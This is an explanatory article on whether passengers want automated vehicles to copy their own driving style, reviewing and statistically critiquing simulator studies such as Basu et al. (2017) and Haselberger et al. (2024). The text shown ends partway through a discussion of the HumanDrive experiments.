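# Do passengers want automated vehicles to drive the way they drive themselves?

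## What would it mean for a car to drive like its passenger?

Automated driving systems take over some or all of the work of driving, such as holding a speed, keeping a distance from other cars, steering and changing lanes. Their designers have to choose among many safe ways of doing each of these things, and a popular answer is to pick the one closest to how the user drives. Since 2016, researchers have put people in simulators and test cars to find out whether they want this.

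Suppose a car is doing 100 km/h on a motorway and comes up behind a lorry doing 80. It has no room to overtake, so it must lose 20 km/h. Here are two ways to do it, with constant braking in both:

| | Early braking | Late braking |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the lorry when braking starts | 72 m | 28 m |
| Time spent braking | 10 s | 2 s |
| Deceleration | 0.6 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |
| Distance to the lorry afterwards | 44 m | 22 m |

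Neither car hits the lorry, and the late-braking car reaches any point further down the road about one second sooner. The two rides would feel very different to a passenger, and a reasonable person could want either.

### What a driving style consists of

Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues (2015), in *A review of research on driving styles and road safety*, define a driving style as a "habitual way of driving" that is characteristic of a driver or a group of drivers. Several older definitions they collected refer to how a person chooses to drive, and one refers to a person's preferred way of driving. Sagberg and colleagues left choice out because much of driving is automatic. If style were defined as a preference, a recording of someone's driving would show what they like, but a habit shaped by skill, local norms and the car itself may not match their preferences.

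Researchers describe a driving style with a few physical quantities, including speed and headway, the distance to the vehicle in front. They usually express headway as the time the car would take to cover that distance, so 44 metres at 80 km/h is about 2 seconds. Time is more convenient because the time gap stays fairly steady while the distance grows with speed. Liu and Selpi (2020), in *Comparison of Car-Following Behavior in Terms of Safety Indicators*, found almost no correlation between drivers' mean speed and their mean time gap in road data from China and Sweden. The most common gap was between 1.5 and 2 seconds among the 12 Chinese drivers and between 1 and 1.5 seconds among the 24 Swedish ones, although many countries advise drivers to leave at least 2 to 3 seconds.

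"Headway" has two meanings in driving research. Highway engineers measure it from front bumper to front bumper, while researchers who study drivers usually mean the open gap between the two vehicles. Green calculates in *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate* that a 1-second gap at 96 km/h is 26.8 metres, and that adding the length of an ordinary car increases it to 1.17 seconds. SAE's standard *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023) is meant to prevent this kind of confusion, but headways from different studies still need to be compared with care.

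Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to crash if both kept their present speed and path. In the example, the car closes on the lorry at 5.6 metres per second, so the time to collision when braking starts is 13 seconds for the early braker and 5 seconds for the late one. Once the speeds match, it becomes infinite however close the car is to the lorry, so a study that reported only time to collision would miss tailgating.

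The body feels acceleration, including braking, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If both cars take half a second to reach their full deceleration, the jerk is about 1.1 m/s³ for the car that brakes early and 5.6 m/s³ for the one that brakes late. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues studied how such motions relate to discomfort in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*. They exposed 23 people in a moving simulator to pulses with peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s² and jerks of 0.5 to 15 m/s³. The late-braking car would exceed the strongest acceleration they used. Some engineers already treat what occupants tolerate and what drivers do as separate quantities. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) describes a way to limit what a learned driving program may do. The limits of its "normal" profile come from thresholds for seated occupants, and those of its "aggressive"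 profile come from the extremes of observed human driving.

### One scale or several

Most studies reduce all this to a single scale from defensive (slower, smoother, more room) to aggressive, usually by making the measures comparable and averaging them. Questionnaires can draw finer distinctions. The Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory, a widely used set of 44 self-report items, separates reckless, anxious, angry and careful driving. But a single scale is practical because researchers can use it to state that a passenger chose a ride more defensive than their own driving, and by how much. It also suits the interfaces that engineers want to build. In *Drive My Way* (2026), a system that adapts its driving to individual users, people judged video clips of the car driving under "conservative", "neutral" and "aggressive" instructions.

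A single defensive-aggressive score leaves out much of how drivers differ. In *Characterisation of Motorway Driving Style Using Naturalistic Driving Data*, Itkonen, Lehtonen and Selpi (2020) took ten measures from 76 people driving instrumented Volvos on Swedish motorways and looked for the fewest dimensions that would describe the differences between them. The best single dimension captured 45% of the variation, and a second added 22%. After the two dimensions were rotated to make them easier to interpret, following distance and acceleration fell mostly on one axis, and speed and lane changing on the other. The two axes correlated only weakly (0.23, not statistically significant), so a driver can be fast and smooth, or slow and jerky. Someone might want a car that keeps their speed but brakes more softly, and a single score couldn't express that preference.

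### Recorded, perceived and preferred style

The question "Do you want the car to drive like you?" has at least two readings, because people may not drive the way they think they do.

A person's *recorded style* is how they drove when researchers measured it. Their *perceived own style* is the one they believe or say is closest to their own. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or by asking participants after each ride how similar it felt to their own driving. Their *preferred style* is the one they rate highest or choose as a passenger. The *preference gap* is preferred style minus recorded style, measured on the same scale for the same person.

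A driver might keep 1.2 seconds behind other cars, believe she keeps 2, and prefer 1.8 as a passenger. Her preference gap is +0.6 seconds, in the defensive direction, but she wants to follow slightly closer than she thinks she does. She could truthfully tell an interviewer that she wants a car that drives much as she does, yet dislike a car that copied her recorded driving. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) built their experiment in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* around this distinction between how people drive and how they think they drive.

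The definition needs both conditions: the same scale allows one style to be subtracted from the other, and comparing styles for the same person avoids misleading averages. If half a group wants to go 10 km/h faster than they drive and the other half 10 km/h slower, the mean gap is zero, but a copy of their own driving suits nobody. It is also easy to mistake a similar measure for the preference gap. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, asked people how fast they would want an automated car to go and how fast they would drive themselves in the same situation. The difference between those answers compares preferred style with perceived own style, since nobody recorded the participants' driving. In any experiment with a fixed set of rides, "preferred" can only mean the best of those offered.

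### Who the passenger is

The industry grades automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (the car drives itself anywhere), and the role of the person in the seat depends on the level. At level 1 the car handles either speed or steering. At level 2 it handles both, but the driver must always watch the road and can override the car at any moment, for example by pressing a pedal. A supervising driver therefore judges each manoeuvre as it happens against what they would have done.

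At level 3, the driver may read or answer messages while the system is in control, but must take over when prompted. Delmas and colleagues call this person a "drivenger", part driver and part passenger, and note that level 3 cars have been available in Germany since May 2022. One reason they give for matching the car's driving to the person's is that a car that has been driving at the person's usual pace hands back control in conditions the person can manage.

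In a level 4 robotaxi, which drives without human help inside a limited area, the rider has no controls and may never have had a licence. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about robotaxis in Wuhan, found that 23% of respondents had no driving experience. These respondents have no driving style for a car to copy and therefore no preference gap, though they can still prefer one ride to another. A result from one of these seats may not apply to the others.

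### Three ways to teach a car a style

*Imitation learning* trains the car to reproduce the actions in recorded human driving. For example, training adjusts the car's program until it brakes as hard as the person did in the same traffic and at the same speed.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses a person's recorded driving to infer a reward function, a formula that scores driving by, say, adding points for progress and subtracting them for harsh braking or closeness to other cars. It searches for a formula under which the recorded driving was a good choice. The car then plans its own manoeuvres to score well, including in situations the person never drove through.

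*Preference elicitation* uses people's responses as passengers, such as which of two rides they preferred, how they rated a ride out of seven, or when they stepped on the brake because the car was too close. It doesn't require recordings of them driving.

Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning both start from recordings of how people drive, so on their own they can't detect a difference between how people drive and how they want to be driven. Asking people questions can also lead to copying, depending on what they are asked. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a driving program by imitation and then use preference learning to place each user on a continuous scale of style. They look for the point that matches the user's own driving style, reasoning that people would expect an automated car to resemble their own habits closely.

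### Why copying looked like the right answer

The idea came partly from learning from demonstration, a method that promised to replace tuning a vehicle's many settings by hand, which was slow and often worked poorly. According to *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, an expert can demonstrate preferences instead of writing them in code. Treating the driving as a record of preferences is harmless there, because the expert is deliberately showing the machine what to do. Researchers then replaced the expert's example with ordinary people's everyday habits. In 2015 Kuderer and colleagues fitted a reward function to each user's own driving. Gu, Dolan and Lee (2016), in *Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles*, did something similar for swerves and described the result as learning "passengers' individual driving styles", although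 the demonstrations came from people driving.

The assumption then went largely unexamined, partly because of how engineers evaluated their models. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) points out that researchers who personalise driving functions commonly measure how closely the model copies recorded driving, when they should aim to satisfy the driver. A model can copy a person's driving perfectly and still annoy them.

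There was also a psychological argument for matching a passenger's own driving style. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks proposed that drivers keep a margin around the car within which they feel safe, and in 1974 Näätänen and Summala developed this into the comfort zone, which drivers leave only when something pushes them to. *Towards understanding driving behaviour and safety efforts* (Summala, 2005) widened the idea to several things that drivers keep within a comfortable range, including safety margins, progress of the trip, obedience to rules and the pleasure of driving. If everyday driving stays within these ranges, and the ranges differ from person to person, then a recording of someone's driving shows what is comfortable for them. A car that drives the same way should feel right to that person, while a stranger's style may fall outside their comfortable ranges.

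In one simulator study, handing over the pedals hardly changed the following distance at which people became uneasy. For *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following*, Siebert, Oehl and colleagues (2017) put 38 people behind another car and changed the time headway in steps as small as a tenth of a second. Half the group reported when the distance stopped or started feeling comfortable, and the other half reported when it felt risky. The average thresholds were between 1.65 and 1.93 seconds when the simulator set the distance and between 1.80 and 2.00 seconds when participants worked the pedals, with no significant difference between the two conditions. Thresholds varied a good deal between individuals, but each person was fairly consistent, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.88 between a person's two thresholds at the same speed. The experiment didn't establish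 that people normally drive at these thresholds, because participants had been told to look for them even when they controlled the distance.

Drivers may well leave their comfort zone, and the theory always allowed for "extra motives", such as hurry or anger, that push them out of it. Bärgman, Smith and Werneke (2015), in *Quantifying drivers' comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries*, had 22 drivers on a test track turn left across the path of an oncoming inflatable car, first as they would on an ordinary trip and then as if late for a job interview. When hurried, they accepted shorter time gaps and cornered harder, and they rated those turns as less comfortable and riskier. A car trained on a recording of a driver running late would copy margins that the driver disliked at the time.

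### How researchers test it

Most experiments take place in driving simulators. A fixed simulator has a wheel, pedals and screens, sometimes inside a complete car cabin; a moving one also tilts and shifts to reproduce some of the feeling of braking and cornering. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, warn that without motion people tend to reach higher speeds and accelerations than they intend, and Green notes that people drive much faster than normal in simulators unless they watch the speedometer. If this makes their recorded style more aggressive than their real one, the simulator accounts for some of any preference gap. Moving simulators can cause motion sickness, which forced 10 of the 42 participants in Haselberger and colleagues' experiment to stop, and those people presumably care about a smooth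 ride.

In a *replay*, the automated car repeats the passenger's own earlier drive, and the passenger usually isn't told. This is the most direct test of copying because it reproduces every habit, but that also makes it hard to tell which habit the passenger liked or disliked. Other researchers hide a human driver in a real car and let the passenger believe that a computer is driving. The passenger feels real forces, but no human repeats a drive exactly.

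Written scenarios are the cheapest method. Delmas and colleagues had 103 licensed drivers read about a character called Charlie, whose car drives him through various combinations of road, weather and traffic, and imagine themselves in his place. This method makes it easy to vary many conditions at once, but participants don't feel the car brake. Road tests involve real motion and real risk, but each participant encounters different traffic. Only two of the 20 earlier studies that Haselberger and colleagues compared put people in ordinary traffic on real highways.

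## What did the first direct test find?

Basu and colleagues had 15 students drive in a simulator and later ride in it as passengers in four driving styles, without telling them that one was their own. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, and most thought the style they preferred was the closest to how they drove. Engineers have since used this as evidence against simply copying users' driving. For example, *MAVERIC* (2023), a paper on personalised automated driving, cites it among earlier work suggesting that people may not want a car to drive exactly as they do.

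Before Basu and colleagues' experiment, Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016), in *Should my car drive as I do?*, invited drivers back to a simulator in Germany to judge different ways of overtaking. Most of the drivers preferred their own way or a similar one. Basu and colleagues' experiment is still a good place to start, because they measured recorded, perceived and preferred style on the same scale for the same people.

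### From the driver's seat to the passenger's

The participants were undergraduate and graduate students with driving licences. Twelve were aged 18 to 24 and the other three were 30 or 31. They had been driving for five and a half years on average. They rated themselves 3.6 on average on a scale from 1 (conservative) to 7 (adventurous), and only one considered himself conservative.

In the first session, participants sat at a table with a steering wheel and pedals, facing a classroom projection screen. After practising for 5 to 10 minutes, they drove a 9.6-mile virtual route, which took 15 to 20 minutes. The route included 14 driving tasks, such as joining an expressway between two cars or parking along a kerb. The researchers told them to drive as they would on real roads and to treat speed limits as they usually did.

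At a later date the same people came back as passengers. An automated car now drove six of the 14 tasks, which the researchers combined into four:

| Task | What the car does | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes lane because the car in front slows down, then merges back | Distance and time headway while following and while changing lane; distance when merging back |
| 2 | Changes lane to get past a slow car while another approaches fast in the next lane, then merges back into steady traffic | Distance and time headway while following and while changing lane |
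| 3 | Comes up to a traffic light, then turns left on green | Braking distance, time to stop, speed before and at the intersection, top speed in the turn |
| 4 | Turns right on green without stopping | Speed at the intersection, top speed in the turn |

Each participant experienced every task in four styles, in random order: a replay of their own driving, a replay of another participant's, and two drives the researchers had driven and recorded themselves, one aggressive and one defensive. Including the other participant's drive made it harder for people to identify their own as the only ordinary one between two extremes.

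After experiencing all four styles on a task, participants gave each style a score out of seven for comfort, safety, preference for everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Basu and colleagues used the last two scores to identify the style each person preferred and the style they thought was most like their own.

### How the researchers disguised people's own driving

If participants had recognised their own driving, they might have liked it out of loyalty or disliked it out of embarrassment. One person in the pilot tests did recognise a replay, because the car braked too early and stopped at an intersection, as he or she had done while struggling with a stiff brake pedal.

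Basu and colleagues therefore adjusted the brake and steering, and on the expressway they smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble in people's recorded driving. In the one example they show, smoothing reduced the variation in lane position by 15%. They also changed the scenery, the look of the other cars and the order of the tasks, but kept the route and traffic conditions the same. They avoided the words "driving style" throughout.

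As a side effect, people judged a slightly smoothed version of their own expressway driving. This probably doesn't matter much for the main result, because the smoothing left the distances between cars unchanged and, if it affected the ratings at all, should have made people's own style more attractive.

### The defensiveness score

To compare rides, the researchers combined the measurements for each task into a single score. They normalised each measurement across participants, which usually means subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ. They reversed the sign of measurements such as speed, where a higher value means more aggressive driving, and then averaged the results, so a higher score means a more defensive ride.

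Task 4 makes the simplest example because it uses only two measurements. The speeds below are invented:

| | Group average | Standard deviation | One driver | Normalised | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at the intersection | 30 km/h | 5 km/h | 35 km/h | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Top speed in the turn | 24 km/h | 4 km/h | 26 km/h | +0.5 | −0.5 |

This driver's defensiveness score is the average of −1.0 and −0.5, or −0.75. The study's defensive car scored 0.72 on this task. If she gave that car her highest preference rating, her preference gap would be 0.72 − (−0.75) = +1.47. If she gave her own replay the highest rating, the gap would be zero.

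The score compares participants with one another, so a zero means "average for these 15 students" and doesn't show how safe the driving was. It also gives some habits extra weight. For example, distance headway and time headway are closely related, so keeping well back from the car ahead counts twice. The score leaves out acceleration and jerk, which a passenger in a real car feels most directly. A few participants mentioned aspects of the driving that it didn't include.

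Averaged over the four tasks, 13 of the 15 participants scored between the aggressive car and the defensive car, and the other two were more defensive than the defensive car. But the two cars didn't bracket most people's driving on every task.

### What people preferred

For each task, Basu and colleagues compared the score of each person's preferred ride with the score of their own driving. The preferred rides were more defensive on average. According to their test, a difference at least this large would arise about 1.2% of the time if people had no overall preference for rides more or less defensive than their own driving (p = .0121).

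The test statistic was 2.58, apparently from 61 pairs of scores, so the average preference gap was about a third of the standard deviation of the gaps (2.58/√61 ≈ 0.33). Because individual preferences varied far more than this average difference, a car that drove more cautiously than each passenger by the same amount would have misjudged many of them.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. This is weak evidence that most of them rejected their own driving, because occasional mistakes could produce the same count even if all 15 liked their own style best. Suppose comparing rides on a screen is hard enough that each participant mistakenly picked another style one time in five. The chance of at least one mistake in four tasks would be 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, so about nine people would still meet the criterion.

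The other six never preferred a different style. Ignoring ties, someone choosing at random among four rides would pick their own on all four tasks once in 256 attempts, so six people are very unlikely to have done this by luck. A sizeable minority seem to have liked a copy of their own driving best, even though nobody had told them whose driving it was.

The shift toward more defensive driving was statistically significant only on task 2 (changing lane with a fast car approaching) and task 3 (stopping at a light and turning left). On task 1, the average choice was more aggressive than people's own driving. Several participants had left more room on this task than the study's defensive car did, and some of them disliked having that much room as passengers. "In this one I felt like we gave a lot of room", one said of a replay of their own driving, adding that it was probably more than they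 would have left themselves.

### Did people recognise their own driving?

On each task, 12 to 14 of the 15 participants (80 to 93%) preferred the ride they thought was closest to their own driving, although some rated another ride equally highly. The defensiveness scores of the preferred ride and the ride they thought was closest to their own had a correlation of .86, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

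But 46 to 67% of participants (7 to 10 of the 15), depending on the task, failed to identify their own driving style. The score of the ride they thought was their own had a correlation of .40 with the score of their actual driving. Basu and colleagues concluded that users want the car to drive "like they *think* they drive".

Participants were poor at recognizing their own drives, but they did better than guessing. The reported percentages imply between 23 and 29 correct identifications out of 60, compared with 15 expected from guessing among four rides. Some errors may have been small, because a stranger's drive could closely resemble the participant's own.

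The paper describes the correlation of .40 as "little correlation", which understates it. If each data point were independent, as the paper's main test assumes, a correlation of .40 would have a p-value of about .002, which is stronger evidence than the paper had for the defensive shift. People seem to have had a rough idea of how they drove, but not one good enough to reliably pick out their own driving.

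The correlation of .86 adds little to the percentages. Whenever a participant chose the same ride as both preferred and most like their own driving, the two scores were identical by definition. This happened in more than four-fifths of cases, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

Participants rated preference and similarity in the same short interview after the rides, so it is unclear which judgment shaped the other. Perhaps they had a picture of their own driving and liked the ride that matched it. Or they may have liked a ride for other reasons and then decided that it must be how they drive, since most people think well of their own driving. The authors seem open to this second explanation, because they suggest that users will probably perceive a car driving in their preferred style as driving like them anyway. If the first explanation is right, a car could ask people to describe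 their driving and use the answer, but under the second, their descriptions might be a poor guide to what they would enjoy. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to ask people how they drive before showing them any rides.

### Could the choice of rides have produced the result?

Participants could only choose among four rides, and the two reference cars weren't equally far from the average participant. This could push the average choice in one direction even if nobody had a preference.

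It's possible to check this with the scores that Basu and colleagues published for the reference cars. Because the scores are normalised across participants, people's own driving should average zero, and so should the strangers' drives, which come from the same group. If everyone chose at random on task 3, the average score of the chosen rides would be

(−1.82 + 0.766 + 0 + 0) / 4 ≈ −0.26.

Random choice would therefore have made people seem to prefer a more *aggressive* ride. They chose more defensive rides on this task, so chance doesn't explain the shift.

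This calculation assumes that the average is zero on each task separately, and the description of the normalisation leaves some doubt about that. But the conclusion for task 3 doesn't depend on that assumption. If people's own driving averaged *a* on this task, random choice would average (2*a* − 1.05)/4, which is more defensive than *a* only when *a* is below about −0.53. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019), a dissertation that retells the experiment, plots the averages on an axis that goes down only to −0.4.

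The same calculation for every task gives a more mixed picture. The last column shows what would happen if people avoided the aggressive car but chose at random among the other three rides:

| Task | Aggressive car | Defensive car | Average if choice is random | Average if people only avoid the aggressive car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.77 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.07 |
| 2 | −0.89 | 1.33 | +0.11 | +0.44 |
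| 3 | −1.82 | 0.77 | −0.26 | +0.26 |
| 4 | −1.49 | 0.72 | −0.19 | +0.24 |

On task 1, even the "defensive" car was slightly more aggressive than the average participant. Participants who drove more defensively than that car and wanted a still gentler ride could get one only if the stranger's drive was gentler than their own. Random choice would produce an aggressive shift here, so the shift that Basu and colleagues observed isn't good evidence that people wanted a more aggressive ride. On task 2, random choice would produce a small defensive shift, so part of the observed shift might be an artefact.

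The last column is a more serious problem for the study's main conclusion. People who disliked the aggressive car but were otherwise indifferent would show a slight aggressive shift on task 1 and a defensive shift on the other three, which resembles what the researchers found. Disliking an aggressive car is a much weaker preference than wanting a car that drives more gently than you do, and a car that copied its user would usually satisfy it. The size of the shift could help distinguish the two, because a real wish for gentler driving should push the averages above those in the last column, but Basu and colleagues plotted the average choices without printing their values. A cleaner experiment would offer each person one ride slightly more defensive than their own driving and one more aggressive by the same amount.

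The available rides also changed between tasks, which complicates the authors' conclusion about context. They found that the preference gap differed significantly between tasks (p = .0101) and concluded that people's preferences change with the driving situation. That may well be true, but even if a passenger had consistently preferred the defensive car and chosen it every time, the score of their choice would have risen from −0.22 on task 1 to 1.33 on task 2.

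### Sixty choices from fifteen people

Fifteen people each made four choices, but the main test treats the resulting set of about 60 choices as if each came from a different person. Someone who wants a gentler ride on one task is more likely to want one on the next, so researchers can learn less about people in general from these choices than they could from 60 separate volunteers.

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates the error with ten rats, each tested on three consecutive days. Treating the 30 measurements as independent gives a significant difference between two groups of rats (p = .045). With the correct number of independent animals, the same test statistic gives p = .069.

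A similar correction to Basu and colleagues' test has two parts. With 15 people instead of 61 pairs, the same statistic of 2.58 gives a p-value of about .02, which is still significant by the usual standard of .05. But the statistic itself may also be too large, because it relies on an estimate of uncertainty that assumes independent choices. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a formula for this inflation, called the design effect:

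design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of observations per group (four choices per person), and ρ measures how alike one person's choices are, from 0 (no more alike than choices by different people) to 1 (identical). Dividing the test statistic by the square root of the design effect gives a rough correction. The corrected p-value would be about .04 if ρ were 0.1, .06 if it were 0.2, and .12 if it were 0.5. The result stops being significant once ρ is above roughly 0.15.

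Basu and colleagues don't report ρ. It may be low, since the tasks shifted people's choices in different directions, and in that case the result would still hold. But the published p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They could have avoided this by averaging each person's four gaps and testing the 15 averages, or by using a statistical model that accounts for differences between people.

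Ties are a smaller complication. When someone gave two rides the same top rating, the researchers counted both. A participant who liked their own style and the defensive car equally contributed one gap of zero and one positive gap, even though a copy of their own driving would have suited them just as well. The main test seems to include 61 pairs, and 15 people with four tasks each would give 60 without ties, so ties probably had little effect unless some ratings were missing.

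The correlations have the same problem with repeated choices. In *Repeated Measures Correlation*, Bakdash and Marusich (2017) show that mixing differences between people with changes within the same person can mislead. In their invented data, ten people each provide five pairs of measurements. The two measurements have a correlation of .96 within each person, but the correlation between people's averages is only .13. Basu and colleagues' figure of .86 could mean that people who think of themselves as defensive drivers prefer defensive rides, which would help a designer decide which customers should get which car. It could also mean that the same person's choices on both questions moved together from task to task, partly because the available rides changed, which would not help with that decision.

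### The simulator and the size of the sample

The simulator didn't move, so nobody felt the car brake or corner. This could bias the result in either direction. People tend to drive too fast in fixed simulators, which would exaggerate the preference gap. But the aggressive rides might have been even less popular in a real car, where passengers would feel the harsh braking.

Participants found the simulator fairly realistic. They compared it with their daily driving on a scale from −3 to +3, and most often answered +1. Four people answered +2, and one answered −2 and complained about the lack of motion. The researchers also found that participants with a year or less of driving experience couldn't use the simulator properly, so in a few cases the recorded "own style" may have shown someone struggling with unfamiliar controls.

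A single drive of 15 to 20 minutes is also limited evidence of a person's driving habits. If a participant happened to brake late at the light that day, the replay would repeat it, and they might reject the ride because it was unlike their normal driving. By contrast, in the German study *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?*, Käthner and Griesche (2017) recorded 25 overtaking manoeuvres per person in each traffic situation and used them to find a representative one.

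With only 15 people, even a real effect is likely to look larger than it is. A small study needs a large observed difference to reach significance, so the small studies that reach it tend to be those in which chance exaggerated the effect. In the simulations in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, significant results overestimated the true effect by about 40% on average when experiments had a 46% chance of detecting it, and by about 80% when the chance was 22%. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) argue in *Crisis Ahead?* that user studies of human-robot interaction may be hard to replicate for some of the same reasons as studies in psychology.

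Basu described the experiment as a "preliminary proof of concept", which seems about right. It showed that designers can't assume people will rate their own driving highest, and that people often fail to recognise their own driving from the passenger seat. These findings motivated Basu's later work on cars that learn by asking passengers to compare rides. There is much less evidence that people in general want a car to drive more defensively than they do. That evidence comes mainly from two of the four tasks, and the choice of rides could have produced some of the shift towards defensive driving. The explanation that people want the style they think is theirs has even weaker support, because the experiment can't show whether that belief came before or after the preference.

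## Do people like being driven by a copy of their own driving?

In a moving simulator, Haselberger and colleagues found that people trusted and enjoyed a replay of their own steering less than a gentler style that engineers had designed. Griesche and colleagues had earlier found that most drivers liked their own way of overtaking, or one close to it. Both results can be right, because people may like a replay of their own driving less than a very smooth ride but more than a stranger's driving. Their opinion of the replay also depends on how many of their mistakes it reproduces.

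### A replay against three designed styles

Haselberger and colleagues recruited 42 people and analysed the 32 who finished without motion sickness. Their average age was 29, and half of the participants had never driven in a simulator before. They sat in the cabin of a Volkswagen Golf, and the test road was a five-kilometre copy of a rural road in Germany with more than 30 bends. The car met four oncoming trucks at the same places on every ride.

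After practicing for 15 minutes on a different road, participants drove the test road, supposedly to get to know it. The researchers secretly recorded them. After a break, participants drove the road again in rain. Each person rode through a replay of their own driving and three designed styles, each with and without rain, for a total of eight rides. The order was random, except that the rainy replay had to come after the rainy drive.

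Only the steering in these replays was the participant's own. The simulator controlled the speed even in the manual drives, because the researchers wanted to study how a car should move within its lane. So the experiment can't show whether people like their own speed, braking or following distance.

The designed styles used settings from an earlier study of people driving on rural roads. The passive style took values near the gentle end of what those drivers did (the 15th percentile), and the sportive style took values near the other end (the 85th percentile). A third style used average acceleration limits and aimed for the centre of the lane at all times. To decide how far the passive and sportive cars should be from the centre, the researchers used a simple formula:

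distance left of centre = *g* × sideways acceleration + *c*

Here *g* describes how much a driver cuts corners and *c* is the driver's usual position on a straight road. In a left-hand bend with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the sportive car's target position was 0.141 × 3 + 0.135 = 0.56 metres left of centre, towards the oncoming lane. The passive car's was 0.042 × 3 − 0.09 = 0.04 metres left of centre.

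| | Passive | Lane-centred | Sportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 3.9 m/s² | 4.7 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Maximum braking | 3.1 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| Target position on a straight road | 9 cm right of centre | Centre | 14 cm left of centre |
| Target position beside an oncoming truck | 22 cm right of centre | Centre | 1 cm right of centre |

All three cars had the same target speed, but the acceleration limits also made the passive car slow down more for tight bends. Sideways acceleration in a bend is speed squared divided by the radius, so in a bend with a radius of 100 metres the limits allow about 71 km/h for the passive car, 78 for the lane-centred one and 86 for the sportive one.

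Participants filled in questionnaires after each ride. These are the averages across both kinds of weather, with higher numbers always better:

| | Passive | Lane-centred | Replay | Sportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.89 | 3.55 | 3.04 |
| Comfort (out of 10) | 8.40 | 7.92 | 7.06 | 5.80 |
| Satisfaction (out of 10) | 8.34 | 7.94 | 6.96 | 5.73 |
| Relaxation (out of 10) | 8.62 | 7.79 | 7.05 | 5.60 |
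| Naturalness of control (out of 10) | 8.44 | 8.01 | 7.98 | 6.84 |

The passive style scored statistically significantly higher than the replay on trust, comfort, satisfaction and relaxation. The replay scored higher than the sportive style on all four. People found their own steering about as natural as the lane-centred car's, so they seem to have found it less pleasant but not strange.

Participants' comfort ratings also varied more for the replay (standard deviation 2.46) than for the passive style (1.41). Part of the reason must be that everyone judged the same passive ride, while each replay was a different drive. But the wider spread also means that a fair number of people rated their own steering highly, which the averages don't show.

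### Why the passive car may have won

The passive car drove more gently than most people do, but it also differed from the replays in other ways. It slowed down for bends, left extra room for oncoming trucks and held its line without wobbling. People who preferred it may have liked only one or two of these things.

Participants also said how relaxed they felt at fixed points during each ride, which makes it possible to check some of the explanations:

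| Average relaxation during the ride | Passive | Replay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oncoming truck | 1.34 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Oncoming truck | 1.31 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Straight road | 1.38 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Bend | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Trucks made the replay more stressful and hardly affected the passive ride, so the passive car's position in the lane probably explains some of its advantage. But people rated the passive ride better even when no truck was in sight. The advantage was almost as large on straight roads as in bends, so slower cornering can't be the whole explanation either, unless people were still thinking of the last bend when they rated the next straight.

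Wobble could make a replay less relaxing on an empty, straight road. Drivers feel each steering correction through their hands and know that they are about to make the next one, but as passengers they only notice the car drifting towards the edge of the lane.

The ratings of the lane-centred car fit this explanation. Its acceleration limits were only average and it didn't move away from trucks, yet it had a higher mean than the replay on every measure in the table of questionnaire results. Participants rated it significantly more reliable than the replay (4.16 against 3.74 out of 5), but Haselberger and colleagues report no significant difference in comfort or satisfaction, so this is suggestive at best. Hardly anyone keeps exactly to the centre of a lane, so if people did prefer this car, it wasn't because it drove like them. Precision doesn't explain everything, though, because participants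 found the passive car significantly more comfortable than the lane-centred one.

The recordings probably contained more wobble than people's everyday driving, because the clear-weather replay repeated each participant's first drive on an unfamiliar road, in a simulator that was new to many of them. A replay also repeats one-off mistakes, such as a late correction or a badly judged bend. This *replay noise* lowers a copy's rating even when the passenger is happy with how they usually drive.

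Participants found the replay slightly more relaxing in rain than in clear weather (0.90 against 0.72), although the difference wasn't significant. Haselberger and colleagues suggest this is because people drove more carefully in the rain. But the rainy drive always came second, after participants had driven the road once and ridden along it several times, so they may instead have become better at steering the simulator.

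The researchers could have measured replay noise by averaging several drives by the same person, or by including replays of other participants' drives, which would have had the same kind of wobble. As they acknowledge, they tested only exact copies and ready-made styles, and people might have preferred a mixture.

### Human driving against machine driving

If smoothness matters this much, passengers might prefer a machine's precision to any human driving style. Researchers at the University of Leeds studied this as part of HumanDrive, a British project to develop automated cars that drive like people.

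In one of the project's experiments, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2022) gave 24 people in a moving simulator a replay of their own driving along with other automated rides. Haselberger and colleagues list the result among those that favour people's own driving, and also cite the experiment as evidence that people consider a car more competent when it follows the centre of the lane closely. These findings are compatible, because someone may prefer their own driving to a computer model of a typical human and still consider a car that stays centred more competent.

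Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, used the same simulator with another 24 people, none of whom rode in a copy of their own driving. The researchers recorded eight other drivers and picked one defensive and one aggressive drive, each typical of its group, to compare with a neural network that controlled the car's speed and steering. Participants rode along five miles of rural and village roads twice with each of the three drivers, once to judge comfort and once to judge naturalness. They gave ratings from −5 to +5 at 24 points along the way and again at the end.

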